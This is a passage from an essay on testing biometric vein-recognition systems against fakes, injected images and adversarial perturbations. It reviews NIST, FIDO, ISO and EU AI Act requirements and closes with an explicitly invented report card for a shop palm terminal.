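If clean error always predicted error under attack, there would be no need to test for both. Gilmer and colleagues cite a result that lends some support to this idea. On one artificial dataset, a network's clean error limits how robust it can be, and trained networks come close to that limit, so the only way to make them much more robust is to make them more accurate.

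Nobody has shown that real images behave like this, and the vein results suggest they don't. The MixUp and label smoothing versions of ResNet18 had similar clean accuracy but very different accuracy under PGD. A stronger attack might narrow that gap, so the clearest evidence that rankings change comes from printed veins, where the result doesn't depend on how well an algorithm searched for adversarial perturbations. On Idiap's finger-vein data, the most accurate matcher accepted nearly all the fakes, while a much less accurate one accepted almost none.

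Biggio and colleagues found the same thing outside biometrics. Eight spam filters performed almost equally well on ordinary email. When a simulated spammer could add or disguise a limited number of words, the filters' performance fell at very different rates, and one filter performed best at every limit. In their intrusion-detection example, one setting of the detector did slightly better in ordinary testing. It became the worse choice once attackers supplied about 1% of the training data, while the other setting's performance barely changed until they supplied more than 30%.

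### Objections about what attackers can do

Most objections concern the claim that real attackers can carry out these attacks.

Attackers rarely have the model's weights, which makes the white-box PGD results weaker estimates of risk. This doesn't refute the premise, because some attacks work without the weights. Printed veins don't require them, and the CAAP patch worked on networks it wasn't designed for. Guo and colleagues also describe attackers who lack the weights but have similar training data. Much vein research uses the same few public datasets, so such an attacker could train a substitute network, although a company's private data might make its product behave differently.

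**Tiny digital changes need access behind the sensor.** This objection largely holds for a sealed terminal but is weaker for phones. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved* reports a testing laboratory's view that injection can happen anywhere between the sensor and the component that compares images, and that most such attacks target Android devices. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn that injection scales better than physical fakes, because an attacker who has found a way in can repeat the attack many times.

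Even then, the attacker seldom needs the change to be tiny. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep the altered image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone trying to enrol twice under different names might need an image that looks like an ordinary palm to a human reviewer, but the reviewer has no original to compare it with. *AGVBench* allows changes of at most a fifth of a brightness level, so its results are weak evidence about the risk at a shop till. They are useful for finding fragile networks before anyone builds a product on them.

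**Attackers try easier attacks first.** Gilmer and colleagues point out that designing a subtle sticker to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign takes expertise and may fail, while knocking the sign over always works. Similarly, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything, so he has no reason to limit himself to small changes. At a palm terminal, an attacker could likewise print the customer's vein pattern instead of designing a patch.

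This is a good reason to test fakes before adversarial perturbations, but it doesn't justify accuracy-only evaluation, because ordinary accuracy tests omit both.

Liveness detection and attempt limits can block attacks that would fool the recognition network. An error rate measured on the network alone overstates the danger if a liveness detector would catch most of the fakes. Finding out whether it would requires testing the whole system with fakes, which is what the argument recommends.

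Attempt limits work well against guessing but poorly against an attack that often succeeds. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system detects fakes to the recommended standard. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt and disable biometric login after 50 or 100 failures, respectively. The table shows an attacker's chance of at least one success if attempts are independent.

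| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (an ordinary impostor at NIST's limit) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 7% (a fake at NIST's recommended limit) | 30% | 52% | More than 99% |

The values in the lower row are too high for an attacker who keeps presenting the same bad print, since the print will probably fail each time for the same reason. They are more realistic for an attacker who can improve the print between attempts. Limiting the number of attempts per account does little against an attacker who tries a few times on each of thousands of accounts.

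### What NIST and FIDO test

Certification already covers part of this problem, but its coverage varies a lot between types of attack.

NIST's guidelines for US federal agencies require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors for every demographic group. They recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. Face recognition systems must detect fakes, and iris and fingerprint systems should, but the passage doesn't mention palms or veins. Tests should show that the system accepts fewer than 7% of fakes.

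Under the guidelines, the operator should check the integrity of the sensor to guard against injection. If a central server makes the comparison, it must authenticate the sensor or device before capture and use a protected channel. The guidelines set no error rate for injected images and specify no test with adversarial perturbations. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has since released criteria for the new version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

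NIST also requires biometrics to be used with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, partly because the false match rate does not account for active attacks. A service that identifies customers by their palms alone would fail this requirement however accurate it was.

The guidelines also require a fixed threshold. Read literally, this could exclude the input-dependent thresholds that Inuma and colleagues proposed to defend against wolf samples, although the requirement seems to be about demographic groups.

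FIDO certifies biometric components at four levels. The table gives the largest error rates that the laboratory may find.

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Ordinary impostors accepted | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Genuine users rejected | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Fakes accepted, for each type | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

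The document is inconsistent about ordinary impostors. Its summary table gives the figures above, but its text applies the 1% limit to levels 1 and 1+ and the 0.01% limit to levels 2 and 2+. The table is almost certainly right. Twenty-five people form only 300 pairs, and even with no false matches in 300 independent comparisons, the upper end of the 80% confidence interval would be about 0.5%. At the levels with 25 people, vendors must support a claim of 0.01% with their own data.

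Laboratories test 14 types of fake, six simpler and eight more difficult, with 15 people. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* describes a fingerprint reader that accepted no ordinary impostors, rejected 3.6% of genuine users and accepted fewer than 1% of fakes in 2,100 attempts. That total fits ten attempts per person with each type, or 150 attempts per type. At the 7% limit, a product could accept ten fakes in those 150 attempts and still pass.

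Palm veins appear in a note about enrolling more than one hand. If either hand will do, the false accept rate for *B* enrolled hands is

1 − (1 − FAR)^*B*,

and this must not exceed 1 in 10,000. A vendor that claims exactly 1 in 10,000 for one hand would have about 1 in 5,000 for two, which is too high. The next claim that the FIDO Alliance allows, 1 in 25,000, gives about 1 in 12,500.

FIDO has a requirement for injection attacks only in its separate programme for checking faces against identity documents. The vendor describes its protections and the laboratory checks the description. Future versions may add tests with actual attacks. Neither programme lists a test with adversarial perturbations.

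### International standards and European law

NIST and FIDO both draw on two international standards. ISO/IEC 19795-1 describes how to test and report ordinary accuracy, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 does the same for detecting fakes. The standards provide methods and metrics, while NIST and FIDO set the pass marks.

In 2023, the Biometrics Security iTC, a technical community that works on biometric evaluation, told NIST that the part of the 2017 edition of 30107-3 cited in the draft guidelines mainly defined metrics and gave little guidance on testing. The 2023 edition added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that it combines the share of fakes accepted with the share of genuine users rejected. This is sensible because it exposes systems like UNIFESP, a LivDet system that kept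 out fakes by rejecting almost everyone. UNIFESP's two rates add up to 99.9%, compared with 35.7% for jiiov.

Standards for injection attacks are newer. The 30107 series covers only attacks at the sensor, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of standard 25456. The draft defines injection attacks to include samples that an attacker has modified to impersonate someone or hide their original characteristics. An adversarially perturbed sample fits that definition, though the draft's examples are deepfake videos.

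A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, is in use and is the basis for the international draft. Its scope, listed in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, includes guidance on planning tests of injection detection but excludes testing with physical fakes. Biometric Update reports that ETSI 119 461, the European standard for proving identity, already requires injection testing.

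Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering adversarial perturbation. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but it doesn't set an error rate or prescribe a test.

The requirement isn't in force yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee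 time to publish technical standards companies can follow to show compliance.

Many palm systems may not fall under Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a terminal that checks a palm against a customer's card.

| Text | Ordinary impostors | Fakes | Injected images | Adversarial perturbation |
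|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | Required, at most 1 in 10,000 | Recommended, below 7% | Sensor checks, no error rate | No test |
| FIDO certification | Required, 1% or 0.01% | Required, 15% or 7% | Documents only, for face identity checks | No test |
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Test method | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Not covered | Test method | Not covered | Only if shown to the sensor |
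| CEN/TS 18099 | Not covered | Not covered | Test guidance | No separate test |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy | No specific test | No specific test | Named as a threat, no test |

The objection therefore succeeds for physical fakes, because a palm reader with a FIDO certificate has been tested against 14 types of them, and its buyer isn't relying on accuracy alone. The objection succeeds only partly for injection attacks. It fails for adversarial perturbations, because none of these texts sets a test for them that a product could pass.

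### When the robustness score becomes the target

Adding a robustness score could create the same problem. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and Gilmer and colleagues think this has happened to accuracy under small perturbations. That measure began as a toy problem that was easy to score. The best solutions mostly train directly on the score, and the benefit doesn't seem to carry over to other attacks.

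They demonstrated this on the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, which left the digit easy to read but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

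A score can also be wrong for the attack it is meant to measure. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found to be weaker than reported. A defence that raises ordinary error may also help an attacker who submits unaltered images until one is accepted. The adversarially trained entry in the face recognition competition had an equal error rate of 39.2%, so an impostor at that threshold would need two or three tries on average.

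This is a reason to distrust any single number, but it doesn't make clean accuracy a better measure of security. Testers can make a score harder to game by keeping some attacks secret from developers, as the organisers of the face competition did, and by adapting their attacks to each product. They can also report every error rate at the same threshold, so that a system can't look robust by rejecting everyone.

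### A report card for an imaginary palm verifier

The following example combines these precautions, and all its numbers are invented. A sealed palm-vein terminal in a shop checks one enrolled hand against the template linked to a customer's card.

The **threat model** follows the scheme of Biggio and colleagues:

- **Goal:** to pay from someone else's account.
- **Knowledge:** the attacker has an infrared photograph of the customer's palm and owns the same model of terminal, but doesn't have the network's weights.
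- **Capability:** he has stolen the card and can show the sensor anything. He gets three attempts and can't open the terminal.

The operating threshold is a similarity of 0.62. The testers set it using a separate group of people to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and used it for every row of the table. They kept the liveness detector on throughout.

| Attempt | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Upper 95% limit |
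|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user, clean hand | 150 of 5,000 rejected | 3% | 3.4% |
| Genuine user, wet or dirty hand | 120 of 1,000 rejected | 12% | 14% |
| Ordinary impostor | 5 of 50,000 accepted | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Printed veins | 6 of 150 accepted | 4% | 8% |
| Palm shown on a screen | 0 of 150 accepted | 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial patch on the attacker's palm | 18 of 150 accepted | 12% | 17% |
| Best wolf sample found, printed | 40 of 5,000 templates matched | 0.8% | Unknown |

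The limits assume independent attempts, so they are somewhat too narrow if the same few people made all the fakes. The wolf sample has no upper limit because a longer search might find a worse sample. The testers used the terminal's own weights for the patch, which gave them more knowledge than the threat model assumes an attacker has. A real attacker would probably succeed less than 12% of the time with the same kind of patch.

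A buyer who saw only the results for clean hands and ordinary impostors would conclude that the terminal meets NIST's accuracy figures. In the full table, the 4% success rate for printed veins is below NIST's recommended limit of 7%, but 150 attempts are too few to be confident that the true rate is also below 7%. The patch's success rate is well above the limit. With three independent attempts, an attacker would succeed about 12% of the time with prints and 32% with the patch.

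The mixture formula turns the table into an overall rate. If 90% of impostors show their own hands, 8% use prints and 2% use patches, then

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0057,

or about 0.57% of impostor attempts. That is 57 times the false match rate, and ordinary impostors account for less than 2% of the successes.

Injection needs a separate entry because an error rate isn't very informative when one flaw could let every image through. Two testers spent ten days trying to send images past the sensor and failed, because the server rejected anything without the sensor's signature. When they switched off the signature check, the system accepted 97% of ordinary stored images of the customer's palm, and 35% of images of the attacker's palm with each pixel changed by up to one brightness level. The system's protection against injection therefore depends mostly on the signature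 check. If that check failed, making the network more robust to perturbations would barely help, because an attacker could still send ordinary images of the customer's palm.

With this card, a shop might reasonably accept the terminal for small purchases and ask for a PIN above a certain amount. The card applies to one version of the software, so if the vendor retrains the network, the testers have to repeat the attacks, even if the clean results improve.
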